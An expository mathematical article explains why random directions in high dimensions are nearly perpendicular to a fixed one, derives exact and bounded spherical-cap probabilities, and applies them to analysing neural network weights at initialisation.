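# Why random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, and how this is used to analyse neural networks at initialisation

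## The question and the terms it needs

In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. Geometers have known versions of this for about a century. It matters for the theory of neural networks because a network's weights point in random directions when training starts. If the network has to learn something that depends on one particular direction, its starting weights will be nearly perpendicular to that direction, and any account of how training finds it has to begin from there. We need to quantify how close to perpendicular a random direction usually is, and how often one is much closer to the fixed direction than usual.

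### Vectors, neurons and random starting weights

A vector x in d dimensions is a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d. Its length |x| is the square root of x₁² + … + x_d². The inner product of two vectors is ⟨x, y⟩ = x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d, and it equals |x| · |y| times the cosine of the angle between them. For two vectors of length 1, the inner product is the cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The vectors of length 1 form the unit sphere, S^(d−1), and each point on it corresponds to one direction in space. The exponent is d−1 because a surface has one dimension fewer than the space around it, so the surface of an ordinary globe is S².

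A neuron has a vector w of d weights. Given an input vector x of the same length, it outputs σ(⟨w, x⟩), where ⟨w, x⟩ is the inner product and σ is a simple function. (Many neurons also add a constant before applying σ, which is not needed here.) The most common textbook choice of σ is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron therefore gives a non-zero output exactly when the angle between x and w is less than 90 degrees. Which inputs give a non-zero output depends only on the direction of w, and doubling the length of w just doubles the output. A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same input, and the number of neurons m is the layer's width.

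Initialisation is the choice of all these weights before training starts. Setting them all to zero fails because neurons that start out identical receive identical corrections and stay identical. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network with four hidden neurons, trained for 3,000 passes through the data to tell a ring of points from a disk. It got 50.0% right from a zero start and 100.0% from a random one. After training from the zero start, all four neurons were still zero.

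*Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) names two standard distributions for the random initial weights, the Gaussian (or normal) and the uniform. Practitioners then set the spread of the weights according to the number of inputs, d. Xavier initialisation, in its simplest form, uses a standard deviation of √(1/d). Kaiming initialisation, meant for ReLU layers, uses √(2/d) to compensate for the half of the inputs that a ReLU turns to zero. The choice of scaling strongly affects whether signals grow or fade across a deep network, but it doesn't change the direction of w, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. The results below concern only directions, so they hold for either scaling.

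### Why Gaussian weights point in a uniformly random direction

Let g be a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of one coordinate gᵢ is proportional to exp(−gᵢ²/2). Because the coordinates are independent, their densities multiply and the exponents add, so the density of g is proportional to exp(−|g|²/2). This density depends only on the length of g, so rotating g does not change its distribution. A random vector with this property is called rotationally symmetric.

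Dividing g by its length gives a point u = g/|g| on the unit sphere. Rotating g rotates u with it, so the distribution of u is also unchanged by every rotation. The only distribution on the sphere with this property is the uniform one, in which the chance of landing in a region equals the region's share of the total area. Eisenbrand (2022), in *Exercises on Measure Concentration*, uses this to sample the sphere by drawing d Gaussian numbers and normalising them. Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, points out that the Gaussian density is both a product over separate coordinates and invariant under rotation, and uses these two properties together to find the volume of the d-dimensional ball.

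If a neuron's weights are drawn uniformly from an interval, the directions of its weight vector are not all equally likely. The vector is spread evenly over a cube, so it points towards the corners somewhat more often than in other directions.

Some networks use orthogonal initialisation instead, where the weight vectors of a layer are exactly perpendicular to one another. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) builds such a layer by drawing a square Gaussian matrix and extracting an orthogonal matrix from it through the QR decomposition, a standard way to turn a set of vectors into perpendicular ones. With the usual sign convention, each neuron's weight vector still has a uniformly random direction. The neurons are no longer independent, but this does not affect statements about a single neuron.

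### The typical overlap

The fixed direction v is a unit vector chosen without reference to the weights. Its overlap with the random direction u is T = ⟨u, v⟩, the cosine of the angle between them. The question is how large T typically is.

The distribution of u is rotationally symmetric, so T has the same distribution for every v. We can therefore take v to be the first coordinate axis, which makes T equal to u₁, the first coordinate of u.

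The mean of T is 0, because u and −u are equally likely. For the size, note that u has length 1, so

u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² = 1

holds every time, with no randomness left in the sum. The d terms all have the same average, since no axis is special. Their averages add up to 1, so each is 1/d. The average of T² is therefore 1/d, and its square root, the typical size of T, is 1/√d.

| Dimension d | Typical overlap 1/√d | Angle with v at that overlap |
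|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 54.7° |
| 100 | 0.100 | 84.3° |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 88.2° |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 89.4° |

In three dimensions, a random direction is usually not nearly perpendicular to a fixed one, which is probably why the general fact feels strange. A neuron whose input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784, and the typical overlap between its random weight vector and a fixed direction is 1/28, an angle of about 88 degrees.

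The derivation is exact in every dimension and asks for less than full rotational symmetry. It needs the coordinates to be interchangeable and their signs to be equally likely either way, so weights drawn uniformly from an interval also give an average T² of exactly 1/d. (If v is not an axis, products of different coordinates enter the calculation, and the sign flips make them average to zero.)

The derivation doesn't give the probability of an overlap several times the typical size. Knowing only that T² averages 1/d, we can't rule out that T is almost always zero and occasionally large. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) gives the usual approximation to the actual distribution for large d, in which |g| is close to √d, so u₁ is close to g₁/√d, which is Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. Under this approximation, about two thirds of all directions have an overlap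 smaller than 1/√d in size, and about 95% have one smaller than 2/√d.

### Caps and equators

The chance that a random direction has a large overlap with v is the fraction of the sphere's area that lies in a cap around v. Ball defines the spherical cap about v as the set of points on the sphere whose inner product with v is at least some threshold t. This cap of height t is the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut perpendicular to v at distance t from the centre. At t = 0 the cap is a hemisphere, and at t = 1 it is the single point v.

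By that definition, "the neuron has overlap at least t with v" and "u lies in the cap of height t about v" describe the same event. Since u is uniform on the sphere, the probability of this event is exactly the fraction of the sphere's area that the cap covers.

There are several ways to measure a cap, and confusing them can easily lead to a wrong exponent. Ball also describes a cap by its radius, the straight-line distance from v to the cap's edge, which is √(2 − 2t) for height t. The cap of height ½ therefore has radius 1. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, measure distance along the surface instead, so the cap of height t has radius arccos t. They also use the letter t differently, for a surface distance. In the case of a hemisphere, they measure t from its edge, and it is slightly larger than the height reached.

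If v is the north pole, the points perpendicular to v form the equator, and the small typical overlap means that most of the sphere's area lies in a thin band around it. This happens because rings of latitude shrink much faster away from the equator in high dimensions. On a globe, the circle at latitude 10° is shorter than the equator by a factor of cos 10°, about 0.985. In d dimensions, the ring at a given latitude is itself a sphere of dimension d−2, and its area shrinks by the cosine raised to the power d−2. For d = 1,000, that factor is (cos 10°)^998, so the ring at 10° has about one four-millionth of the equator's area. Eisenbrand gives an exercise to prove that 90% of the sphere lies within a fixed multiple of 1/√d of the equator. For large d that multiple is about 1.64, so in 10,000 dimensions 90% of a sphere 2 units across lies in a slab about 0.033 thick.

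The choice of pole was arbitrary, so nearly all of the area is also close to the equator of any other pole. This seems contradictory, because area close to every equator should be close to where the equators all meet, and the sphere has no points there. Ball raises the same puzzle for the solid ball. A ball of volume 1 in 120 dimensions is more than five units across, and about 96% of it lies in a central slab of width 1, whatever the slab's orientation, yet most of its volume is near the surface.

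For each pole, most points lie near that pole's equator, but no point lies near every equator at once, because every u is itself a pole and its overlap with itself is 1. The band around each equator leaves out a small part of the sphere, and that part differs from pole to pole. If the poles are the 1,000 coordinate axes in 1,000 dimensions, a random u has a little under a 5% chance of falling outside the band of half-width 2/√d around any one equator, so it falls outside about 45 of the 1,000 bands. It cannot be very close to all 1,000 equators, because its squared coordinates must add up to 1.

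### Where the idea comes from

Paul Lévy found the general principle behind this. Ledoux dates it to 1919 in *The concentration of measure phenomenon*, and Milman to 1922 in *Spaces of Large Dimension; Some Counter-Intuitive Results*. Lévy worked on the isoperimetric problem for the sphere, which is to find the region of a given area with the shortest boundary. That region is a cap. It follows that if any region covering half the sphere, however oddly shaped, is enlarged to include all points within a small distance of it, it covers at least as much as an equally enlarged hemisphere, which in high dimensions is almost the whole sphere. Pestov (2001) writes in *MM-Spaces and Group Actions* that Lévy's proof became rigorous only much later, through the work of Mikhail Gromov.

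The result became a widely used tool after Vitali Milman used it, around 1970, in a proof of Aryeh Dvoretzky's theorem, which states that every symmetric convex body of high dimension has slices that are almost ellipsoids. Milman chose the slice at random and used Lévy's inequality to show that such a slice is usually almost an ellipsoid. Proofs about neural networks also use the fact that almost every direction behaves the same way to justify choosing one at random.

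### What to settle before calculating

A claim about overlap needs three decisions, and leaving one of them vague is a common source of error.

The first thing to specify is which vector is random. Usually it is the weight vector w, but the calculation is symmetric, so a fixed w and an input x with a uniformly random direction give the same distribution of T. If both are random and independent, one can fix either at its sampled value and calculate with the other, since the answer does not depend on that value.

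The fixed direction must be chosen before the random one is drawn. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (2026) states this condition clearly. Its lemma on initialisation conditions on the target vector, then draws the initial weights uniformly from the sphere, independently of the target. For r transformed copies of the target that are nearly perpendicular to one another, the squared overlaps between the weights and the copies add up to about r/d, or 1/d per copy on average. The probability that the sum misses r/d by more than a given fraction shrinks exponentially in r, so the estimate is sharp only when there are many copies. A single squared overlap varies widely around 1/d.

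The result requires the two directions to be independent. Someone who looks at the weights first and then picks v = u gets an overlap of 1 in any dimension. The overlap argument also does not cover an input that an attacker has built with knowledge of the weights, or a weight vector after even one step of training, because that step used data that depend on the target.

Last, the event may be one-sided, T ≥ t, or two-sided, |T| ≥ t. The two-sided event consists of two caps, one around v and one around −v, and for t above zero it is exactly twice as likely. A factor of 2 in front of a published bound often comes only from this choice, though it can also come from slack in the proof. Which event to use depends on the neuron and the target. The sign matters for a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for an input if its weights have overlap −0.3 with that input, but a positive value if the overlap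 is +0.3. If the function to be learned depends only on the square of ⟨v, x⟩, then v and −v describe the same function, and starting at −0.3 is as good as starting at +0.3.

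## Computing the chance of alignment exactly

In 1,000 dimensions, an overlap of 0.1 is a little over three times the typical size of 1/√d, and an overlap of 0.5 is almost sixteen times. To find how rare such overlaps are, we need the share of the sphere inside the cap of height t, which we can calculate exactly for any d and t.

### Slicing the sphere

Let v be the first coordinate axis again, so that T = u₁. We can then find the distribution of T by cutting the sphere into thin slices perpendicular to v. *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023) and *Almost Optimal Pseudorandom Generators for Spherical Caps* (2014) both use this method.

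The slice at u₁ = s is a ring of latitude with radius √(1−s²), so its area is proportional to (√(1−s²))^(d−2).

A slice also has a width, which depends on how the surface is tilted. Near the equator the surface runs parallel to v, so a band covering overlaps from s to s + ds is about ds wide. Near the pole the surface is almost perpendicular to v, so a band covering the same range of overlaps is much wider. If θ is the angle from v, then s = cos θ, and a step ds corresponds to an angle of ds/√(1−s²). Dividing by √(1−s²) cancels one of the d−2 powers of the radius and leaves (√(1−s²))^(d−3).

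To turn this into a probability density we divide by the area of the whole sphere, which is 2π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole: Γ(n) = (n−1)! for whole n, and Γ(½) = √π. The result is

f(s) = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d−1)/2)) · (1−s²)^((d−3)/2), for s between −1 and 1,

and P(T ≥ t) is the integral of f from t to 1. The constant in front is the height of the density at s = 0. For large d it is close to √(d/2π), which is about 12.6 at d = 1,000.

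Papers use different exponents for the same calculation. *A Quantum Speed-Up for Approximating the Top Eigenvectors of a Matrix* (Chen, Gilyén and de Wolf, 2024) integrates over the angle instead of the overlap, so it has (sin θ)^(d−2) and no tilt factor. Integrating over a whole cap then gives a factor of (1−t²)^((d−1)/2), which is the sine to the power d−1. All of these are correct, but mixing them up changes the answer by a factor of √(1−t²) or its square.

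### Three equivalent forms

There is a second route to the same distribution that needs no geometry. Write u = g/|g| with g a vector of independent Gaussians, and let V = g₂² + … + g_d². Then

T² = g₁² / (g₁² + V).

V is a sum of d−1 squared standard Gaussians, so it is a chi-square variable with d−1 degrees of freedom, and it is independent of g₁. Frankl and Maehara (1990), in *Some Geometric Applications of the Beta Distribution*, start from the standard fact that if X and Y are independent chi-square variables with a and b degrees of freedom, then X/(X+Y) follows the Beta(a/2, b/2) distribution. So T² follows Beta(1/2, (d−1)/2). They prove a more general result, for a random subspace of any dimension instead of a random line, and use it to sharpen the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about compressing data by random projection.

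The Beta form is the most convenient for computing averages. It gives T² a mean of 1/d, as before, and a variance of 2(d−1)/(d²(d+2)). For large d, the standard deviation of T² is about 1.4/d, which is larger than its mean.

For the chance itself, we need the regularised incomplete beta function,

I_x(a, b) = ∫₀ˣ y^(a−1)(1−y)^(b−1) dy / ∫₀¹ y^(a−1)(1−y)^(b−1) dy,

which is the probability that a Beta(a, b) variable is at most x. Since 1 − T² follows Beta((d−1)/2, 1/2), and T is as likely to be positive as negative,

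P(T ≥ t) = ½ I_(1−t²)((d−1)/2, ½), for t between 0 and 1.

For a negative threshold −t the chance is 1 minus this. Shengqiao Li published the formula in 2011 as the area of a spherical cap. Sidiropoulos (2014), in *N-sphere chord length distribution*, used it to find the distribution of the distance between two random points on a unit sphere. This is the same problem because that distance is √(2−2T). Mahmood (2026), in *Joint Source-Channel Coding of Gaussian Sources over Block Erasure Channels*, used it to calculate the chance that a random codeword lands close enough to a given signal.

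The third form is the easiest to compute. Dividing T² by 1 − T² gives g₁²/V, so

R = T√(d−1) / √(1−T²) = g₁ / √(V/(d−1)).

The right-hand side is the definition of Student's t distribution with d−1 degrees of freedom, the one used in the ordinary t-test. *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) derives the density f from this relation, without slicing. Because R increases with T, the chance that T exceeds t is the chance that R exceeds the corresponding value, which any statistics package or spreadsheet can compute. For d = 1,000 and t = 0.1, that value is R = 0.1 × √999 / √0.99 = 3.177, and the upper tail of Student's distribution with 999 degrees of freedom beyond 3.177 is 0.000768. A threshold of 1/√d gives R = 1 for every d.

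### Checking the formula where the answer is known

In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and the cap of height t is the arc within an angle arccos t on either side of v, which covers a fraction arccos(t)/π of the circle. The formula gives the same result, since at d = 2 the density is 1/(π√(1−s²)), whose integral from t to 1 is arccos(t)/π. This density is lowest at s = 0 and grows without limit towards ±1, so in the plane a random direction's overlap with v is more likely to be close to ±1 than close to 0.

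At d = 3 the exponent is zero, so the density is ½ everywhere between −1 and 1, and the chance that the overlap exceeds t is (1−t)/2. Overlaps start to concentrate near zero only at d = 4, where the density is a semicircle.

Both checks are worth making because published versions of the formula contain errors. The web page *Area and volume of hypersphere cap* defines I_x without its denominator and omits a factor of 2 from the sphere's area. These mistakes cancel at d = 3, but at d = 2 the formula gives an arc π/2 times the correct length. Sidiropoulos prints the two cases of the distribution function of T in the wrong order, so the chance of an overlap of at most 1 comes out as 0 instead of 1.

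Sidiropoulos also gives a rule for stepping from one dimension to another. Raising the first parameter of the incomplete beta function by one, which raises d by two, subtracts a positive amount:

I_x(a+1, b) = I_x(a, b) − xᵃ(1−x)ᵇ / (a B(a, b)),

where B(a, b) is the denominator in the definition of I_x. Starting from (1−t)/2 at d = 3, one step gives ½ − ¾t + ¼t³ at d = 5. For t = 0.5 the chance drops from 0.25 to about 0.156. The subtracted term is positive whenever t is strictly between 0 and 1, so the rule also proves that the chance of any fixed positive overlap keeps falling as dimensions are added two at a time.

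### The normal limit and where it misleads

Because |g| is close to √d for large d, the distribution of √d · T tends to the standard normal. *Density of Spherically-Embedded Stiefel and Grassmann Codes* (Pitaval, Wei and colleagues, 2017) credits this result to Émile Borel. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou, 2026) uses it in a proof about the random noise added to published statistics to protect individuals' data. The paper notes, without giving a rate, that the convergence is uniform, meaning that the largest gap over all thresholds between the two distribution functions goes to zero.

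A uniform gap is an absolute difference between probabilities, so it is not very informative about rare events, where the ratio matters. If the true chance is 10^−64, approximations of 10^−56 and zero are both wrong by less than 10^−55. Here are the exact and normal values at d = 1,000, where the normal value is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds √d · t.

| Threshold t | Exact chance | Normal value | Normal ÷ exact |
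|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0316 (= 1/√d) | 0.1588 | 0.1587 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.000768 | 0.000783 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 8.6 × 10^−11 | 1.3 × 10^−10 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 × 10^−22 | 1.2 × 10^−21 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 × 10^−65 | 1.3 × 10^−56 | 1.3 × 10^8 |

The normal approximation is good enough for almost any purpose at t = 0.1, but at t = 0.5 it is 130 million times too large. Using it to estimate how many random neurons are needed to get one with an overlap of 0.5 would therefore give a number 130 million times too small.

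The cause is visible in the exponents. The exact chance contains the factor (1−t²)^((d−1)/2), which for large d is roughly

exp(−(d/2)(t² + t⁴/2 + t⁶/3 + …)),

and the normal value keeps only the t² term. The first term it drops is dt⁴/4. This is harmless as long as t is well below d^(−1/4), which is about 0.18 at d = 1,000. At t = 0.1 the dropped term is 0.025, but at t = 0.5 the dropped terms add up to almost 19, and e^19 is well over a hundred million.

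For small thresholds the error has the opposite sign. *Smoothed Analysis of the Condition Numbers and Growth Factors of Matrices* proves that the exact chance is at least the normal value whenever t is at most 1/√d, for every d ≥ 2. The proof uses the Student form, since Student's distribution has heavier tails than the normal. The difference is tiny in high dimensions, as the first row of the table shows, but at d = 3 and t = 0.577 the exact chance is 0.211 and the normal value is 0.159. For large d, expanding the density in powers of 1/d shows that the two values are equal at about t = 1.73/√d.

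In low dimensions the normal approximation also assigns some probability to impossible overlaps. At d = 10 it gives a 0.00078 chance that the overlap exceeds 1.

### Calculating very small chances

Standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent positive numbers below about 10^−324. At d = 10,000 and t = 0.5 the exact chance is about 10^−627, so a program that calculates it directly returns zero. The gamma function Γ(d/2) is too large to represent once d passes 343, although the ratio of gamma functions in the density is only about √(d/2).

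Taking logarithms solves both problems. Mahmood splits the chance into three factors,

P(T ≥ t) = λ · (1−t²)^((d−1)/2) · ℓ, with λ = Γ(d/2) / (√π (d−1) Γ((d−1)/2)).

The factor λ is close to 1/√(2πd), and ℓ is a correction that lies between 1 and 1/t. When t is well above 1/√d, ℓ is close to 1/t. For d = 1,000 and t = 0.5 the natural logarithms are

- −4.373 for λ, from a library function for the logarithm of Γ
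- −143.697 for the power of 1−t²
- 0.690 for ℓ

They add up to −147.380, and dividing by ln 10 = 2.3026 gives −64.006, the exponent in base 10. Using 1/t for ℓ would have changed the chance by only 0.3%. The split also gives the true rate of decay. At a fixed t, each extra dimension multiplies the chance by about √(1−t²), which is 0.866 at t = 0.5. The chance also contains a factor of 1/√d, which shrinks more slowly.

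Two other methods produce wrong answers without warning. The first is calculating an upper tail as 1 minus the distribution function. At d = 1,000 and t = 0.3, the distribution function differs from 1 by about 10^−22, so the computer rounds it to 1 and the subtraction gives zero. Statistics packages have a separate upper-tail function that avoids this. The second is running the dimension-stepping rule forward from d = 3. Each step subtracts one rounded number from another, and the rounding errors soon far exceed the true result, which falls towards 10^−64.

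Simulation is a good check for moderate thresholds. Each trial needs only g₁ and one chi-square variable, not 1,000 Gaussians, and about 30 million trials are enough to distinguish 0.000768 from 0.000783 with reasonable confidence. Simulation can't check the smaller values. A machine running 10^18 trials a second for the age of the universe would complete about 4 × 10^35 trials, and the chance that any of them produced an overlap of 0.5 in 1,000 dimensions would be about 4 × 10^−29.

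If N trials produce no successes, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance is below about 3/N. A trillion trials without a success therefore rule out only chances above 3 × 10^−12. The exact value and the normal value are both below that, so we can't tell from the experiment which is right. A better test is to calculate the chance through both the Student form and the incomplete beta form, in software that carries a few hundred digits, and see whether the results agree.

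## Choosing an upper bound and proving it

A computer can give the exact chance for any particular d and t. A proof about networks of every size needs an inequality that holds for all d and t at once, and that is simple enough to add up over many neurons or to solve for t. The usual choice is

P(T ≥ t) ≤ exp(−dt²/2), for t between 0 and 1.

We call this the plain exponential bound. It has two short proofs, one by geometry and one by averaging powers of T. Sharper bounds take little more work, and which one to use depends mostly on how large t is.

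### Fitting a cone into a ball

Ball turns the question about area into one about volume. The segments from the centre of the sphere to the points of the cap fill a solid cone with a rounded end. This cone takes up the same share of the solid ball's volume as the cap takes of the sphere's area, so it is enough to show that the cone's share is small.

The cone fits inside a ball of radius √(1−t²) centred at tv, the middle of the flat cut. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so

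P(T ≥ t) ≤ (1−t²)^(d/2) ≤ exp(−dt²/2),

where the last step uses 1 − x ≤ exp(−x).

To check that the cone fits inside the ball of radius √(1 − t²) around tv, take a point ru in the cone, where r is between 0 and 1 and u is a unit vector whose overlap with v is s ≥ t. Its squared distance from tv is r² − 2rst + t². As a function of r this is an upward-opening parabola, so it is largest at r = 0 or r = 1. At r = 1 it equals 1 − 2st + t², which is at most 1 − t² because s ≥ t. At r = 0, the tip of the cone, it equals t², which is at most 1 − t² only if t ≤ 1/√2, about 0.707. For larger t the tip lies outside the ball.

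Ball restricts his proof to t ≤ 1/√2 for this reason. The lecture notes *Measure Concentration for the Sphere* repeat the argument without the restriction, but the bound (1−t²)^(d/2) is false for t close to 1. For example, at d = 3 and t = 0.99, the exact chance is 0.005 and the bound is 0.0028.

The plain exponential bound is still true there, and a different ball proves it. For t > 1/√2, use the ball of radius 1/(2t) centred at v/(2t), which has the tip of the cone on its surface. The squared distance from its centre to ru is

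r² − rs/t + 1/(4t²) ≤ r² − r + 1/(4t²) ≤ 1/(4t²),

since s ≥ t and r ≤ 1. The cone therefore fits, and P(T ≥ t) ≤ (2t)^(−d). This is at most exp(−dt²/2) as long as ln(2t) ≥ t²/2. At t = 1/√2 the two sides are 0.347 and 0.25, and the gap widens as t grows to 1, because its derivative 1/t − t is positive. The two balls coincide at t = 1/√2.

### Averaging the exponential

The other proof needs no cases. Since T² follows the Beta(1/2, (d−1)/2) distribution, the average of an even power of T is

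E T^(2j) = (2j−1)!! / (d(d+2)…(d+2j−2)),

where E means the average and (2j−1)!! is the product of the odd numbers from 1 to 2j−1. For j = 1 this is the familiar 1/d, and for j = 2 it is 3/(d(d+2)). A Gaussian variable with variance 1/d has the same numerators but d^j underneath. Every even power of T therefore has an average no larger than the Gaussian one, and the odd powers average to zero for both.

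Now take any number z and expand exp(zT) as a power series. Only the even terms survive the averaging, and (2j)! = (2j−1)!! · 2^j · j!, so

E exp(zT) = Σ z^(2j) / (2^j j! · d(d+2)…(d+2j−2)) ≤ Σ (z²/2d)^j / j! = exp(z²/(2d)).

Chernoff's argument turns this into a bound on the chance. For z > 0, exp(zT) is at least exp(zt) whenever T ≥ t, and it is positive the rest of the time. Its average is therefore at least exp(zt) · P(T ≥ t), which gives

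P(T ≥ t) ≤ exp(z²/(2d) − zt).

Choosing z = dt makes the right-hand side smallest and gives the bound exp(−dt²/2) for every d and t.

Marchal and Arbel (2017), in *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions*, make this term-by-term comparison for every Beta distribution whose two parameters are equal. It applies here because (1+T)/2 follows Beta((d−1)/2, (d−1)/2). A variable X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with proxy variance σ² if E exp(z(X−μ)) ≤ exp(z²σ²/2) for all z. The smallest such σ² is never below the variance of X, and Marchal and Arbel prove that for a Beta distribution the two are equal exactly when its parameters are equal. The smallest proxy variance of T is therefore its variance, 1/d, so no argument of this type can improve the constant in the exponent.

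If we knew only that T lies between −1 and 1 and has mean 0, the best general result would be Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a proxy variance of 1 and the bound exp(−t²/2). At t = 0.5 the bound is 0.88 in any dimension.

### Sharper bounds

Earlier we wrote the exact chance as a constant, times (1−t²)^((d−1)/2), times a correction ℓ between 1 and 1/t. Two of the sharper bounds come directly from working out what ℓ is. The chance is a constant times the integral of (1−s²)^((d−3)/2) from t to 1. Put an extra factor of s inside that integral and it has a closed form, (1−t²)^((d−1)/2)/(d−1). So ℓ is the average of 1/s over heights s between t and 1, with weights s(1−s²)^((d−3)/2). The constant in front is 1/(√(2π)κ_d), where

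κ_d = √2 Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2)

is the mean length of a vector of d standard Gaussians. It lies between √(d−½) and √d.

Every s in the average is at least t, so ℓ ≤ 1/t and

P(T ≥ t) ≤ (1−t²)^((d−1)/2) / (t√(2π)κ_d).

We call this the 1/t bound. *Behavior of Weak Type Bounds for High Dimensional Maximal Operators* (Aldaz and Pérez Lázaro, 2009) proves a version with almost the same constant in a few lines. The proof uses the same method of inserting a factor and bounding it by its extreme value.

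The 1/t bound is useless near t = 0, where it goes to infinity. For small t we can use the fact that ℓ falls as t rises, since raising t removes the largest values of 1/s from the average. The ratio of the chance to (1−t²)^((d−1)/2) therefore falls too. At t = 0 it is ½, because the cap is a hemisphere, and so

P(T ≥ t) ≤ ½(1−t²)^((d−1)/2).

A picture proof of this half-sphere bound also appears in *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* by Guillaume Aubrun and Stanisław Szarek. We cut the solid unit ball at height t and keep the piece beyond the cut. Its boundary is the cap plus a flat disc of radius √(1−t²). The half ball with the same radius, built on the same side of this disc, contains the piece we kept. When one convex body contains another, it has at least as much surface area. The two bodies share the flat disc, so the cap has at most the area of the curved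 half-sphere, which is ½(1−t²)^((d−1)/2) of the area of the unit sphere.

Aubrun and Szarek also bound the chance by ½exp(−dx²/2) for d > 2, but their x is an angle, measured up from the equator to the edge of the cap. The height of that edge is t = sin x. Since x = arcsin t is at least t,

P(T ≥ t) ≤ ½exp(−d(arcsin t)²/2) ≤ ½exp(−dt²/2),

so the bound carries over to height and loses a little on the way.

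Aubrun and colleagues prove the angle version by induction. They multiply the cap's share of the sphere by 2exp(dx²/2) and show that the product doesn't grow when d increases by two, which reduces to the inequality cos x ≤ exp(−x²/2). They then use calculus and some numerical work to check that the product is at most 1 for d = 3 and d = 4. For d = 2 the angle version is false when x is between about 61 and 68 degrees.

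If we only want the height version, there is a shorter proof. Let G(t) = ½exp(−dt²/2) − P(T ≥ t), which we want to show is never negative. G(0) = 0 and G(1) = ½exp(−d/2) > 0. The slope of G is the density f(t) minus ½dt·exp(−dt²/2), which is positive for t near 0. The ratio of these two terms falls as t rises. To see this, differentiate its logarithm, which gives

−1/t + t(3−dt²)/(1−t²).

This is never positive if 1 − 4t² + dt⁴ ≥ 0, which holds for d ≥ 4 because the left side equals (1 − 2t²)² + (d − 4)t⁴. So G rises at first, and once it starts to fall it keeps falling. Its minimum is therefore at an endpoint, where G ≥ 0. For d = 3 the claim is 1 − t ≤ exp(−3t²/2), which is easy to check directly.

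### Which bound to use

| | d = 100, t = 0.3 | d = 1,000, t = 0.1 | d = 1,000, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chance | 0.00115 | 0.000768 | 9.86 × 10^−65 |
| (1−t²)^((d−1)/2) / (t√(2π)κ_d) | 0.00125 | 0.000833 | 9.89 × 10^−65 |
| ½(1−t²)^((d−1)/2) | 0.00469 | 0.00330 | 1.96 × 10^−63 |
| ½exp(−d(arcsin t)²/2) | 0.00482 | 0.00331 | 1.47 × 10^−60 |
| ½exp(−dt²/2) | 0.00555 | 0.00337 | 2.58 × 10^−55 |
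| exp(−dt²/2) | 0.0111 | 0.00674 | 5.17 × 10^−55 |

In the first two columns the plain exponential bound is nine or ten times too large, mostly because it lacks the factor 1/(t√(2πd)), which is about 0.13 in both cases. In the last column it is five billion times too large because its exponent is wrong. Each extra dimension multiplies the plain bound by exp(−0.125), about 0.882, while the true probability is multiplied by about 0.866, and the difference compounds over 1,000 dimensions.

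For a quick estimate, the plain exponential bound is fine as long as t is well below d^(−1/4). It is also easy to solve for t, since taking t = √(2 ln(1/δ)/d) makes the chance at most δ. With d = 1,000 and δ = one in a million, this gives t = 0.166, while the exact threshold is 0.150. At t = 0.150 the bound overstates the chance by a factor of about 14, but its threshold is only 11% too high because the chance falls so steeply with t. Sharper bounds therefore gain very little in the many proofs that only need a threshold.

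For a clean proof I would use the moment argument, because it places no restriction on t and because its inequality E exp(zT) ≤ exp(z²/(2d)) can be multiplied across independent neurons to bound the sum of their overlaps. For a proof involving the probability that |T| ≥ t, the halved form ½exp(−dt²/2) is neatest, because the ½ cancels the factor of 2 from the two caps.

The 1/t bound is the one to use for a tight constant, or for any fixed t such as 0.5. Its relative error is at most about 1/(dt²), so it becomes more accurate as the event gets rarer. It is tighter than the half-sphere bound once t is above roughly 0.8/√d. Below that, the event isn't rare, and the exact formula is a better choice than any of these bounds.

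### Converting published bounds

Authors describe the same cap in at least five ways. The table gives the height for each, with the cap of height 0.1 as an example.

| The cap consists of all u with | Height t | Value when t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| overlap at least t with v | t | 0.1 |
| angle at most θ from v | cos θ | 84.3° (1.471 radians) |
| angle at least x above the equator | sin x | 5.7° (0.1002 radians) |
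| straight-line distance at most r from v | 1 − r²/2 | 1.342 |
| depth at most h below the top of the cap | 1 − h | 0.9 |

The third row is the easiest to misuse without noticing, because x and t are almost equal when they are small. Take d = 1,000 and a cap that starts 30 degrees above the equator, so x = 0.524 and t = 0.5. If we put 0.524 into the half-sphere bound as a height, we get 1.5 × 10^−70. The exact chance is about 600,000 times larger, so this result is not an upper bound. The angle should be used in ½exp(−dx²/2) instead.

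When a cap is described by its straight-line distance r, its height is 1 − r²/2, which is easy to miswrite as 1 − r. With r = 0.9 the height is 0.595, not 0.1. In 100 dimensions, a cap of height 0.595 covers about 3 × 10^−11 of the sphere, while one of height 0.1 covers 0.16.

The lecture notes on measure concentration contain a slip of this kind. They consider the points at a straight-line distance of more than δ from a hemisphere, which form a cap of height δcos(θ/2), where θ is at most 90 degrees. The height is therefore at least δ/√2. The notes print √2·δ, and conclude that the cap's share is at most exp(−dδ²). For d = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 that is 0.000045, and the exact share is 0.00078. The correct step gives exp(−dδ²/4), or 0.082. (The theorem they are proving, with 2exp(−dδ²/2), is true.)

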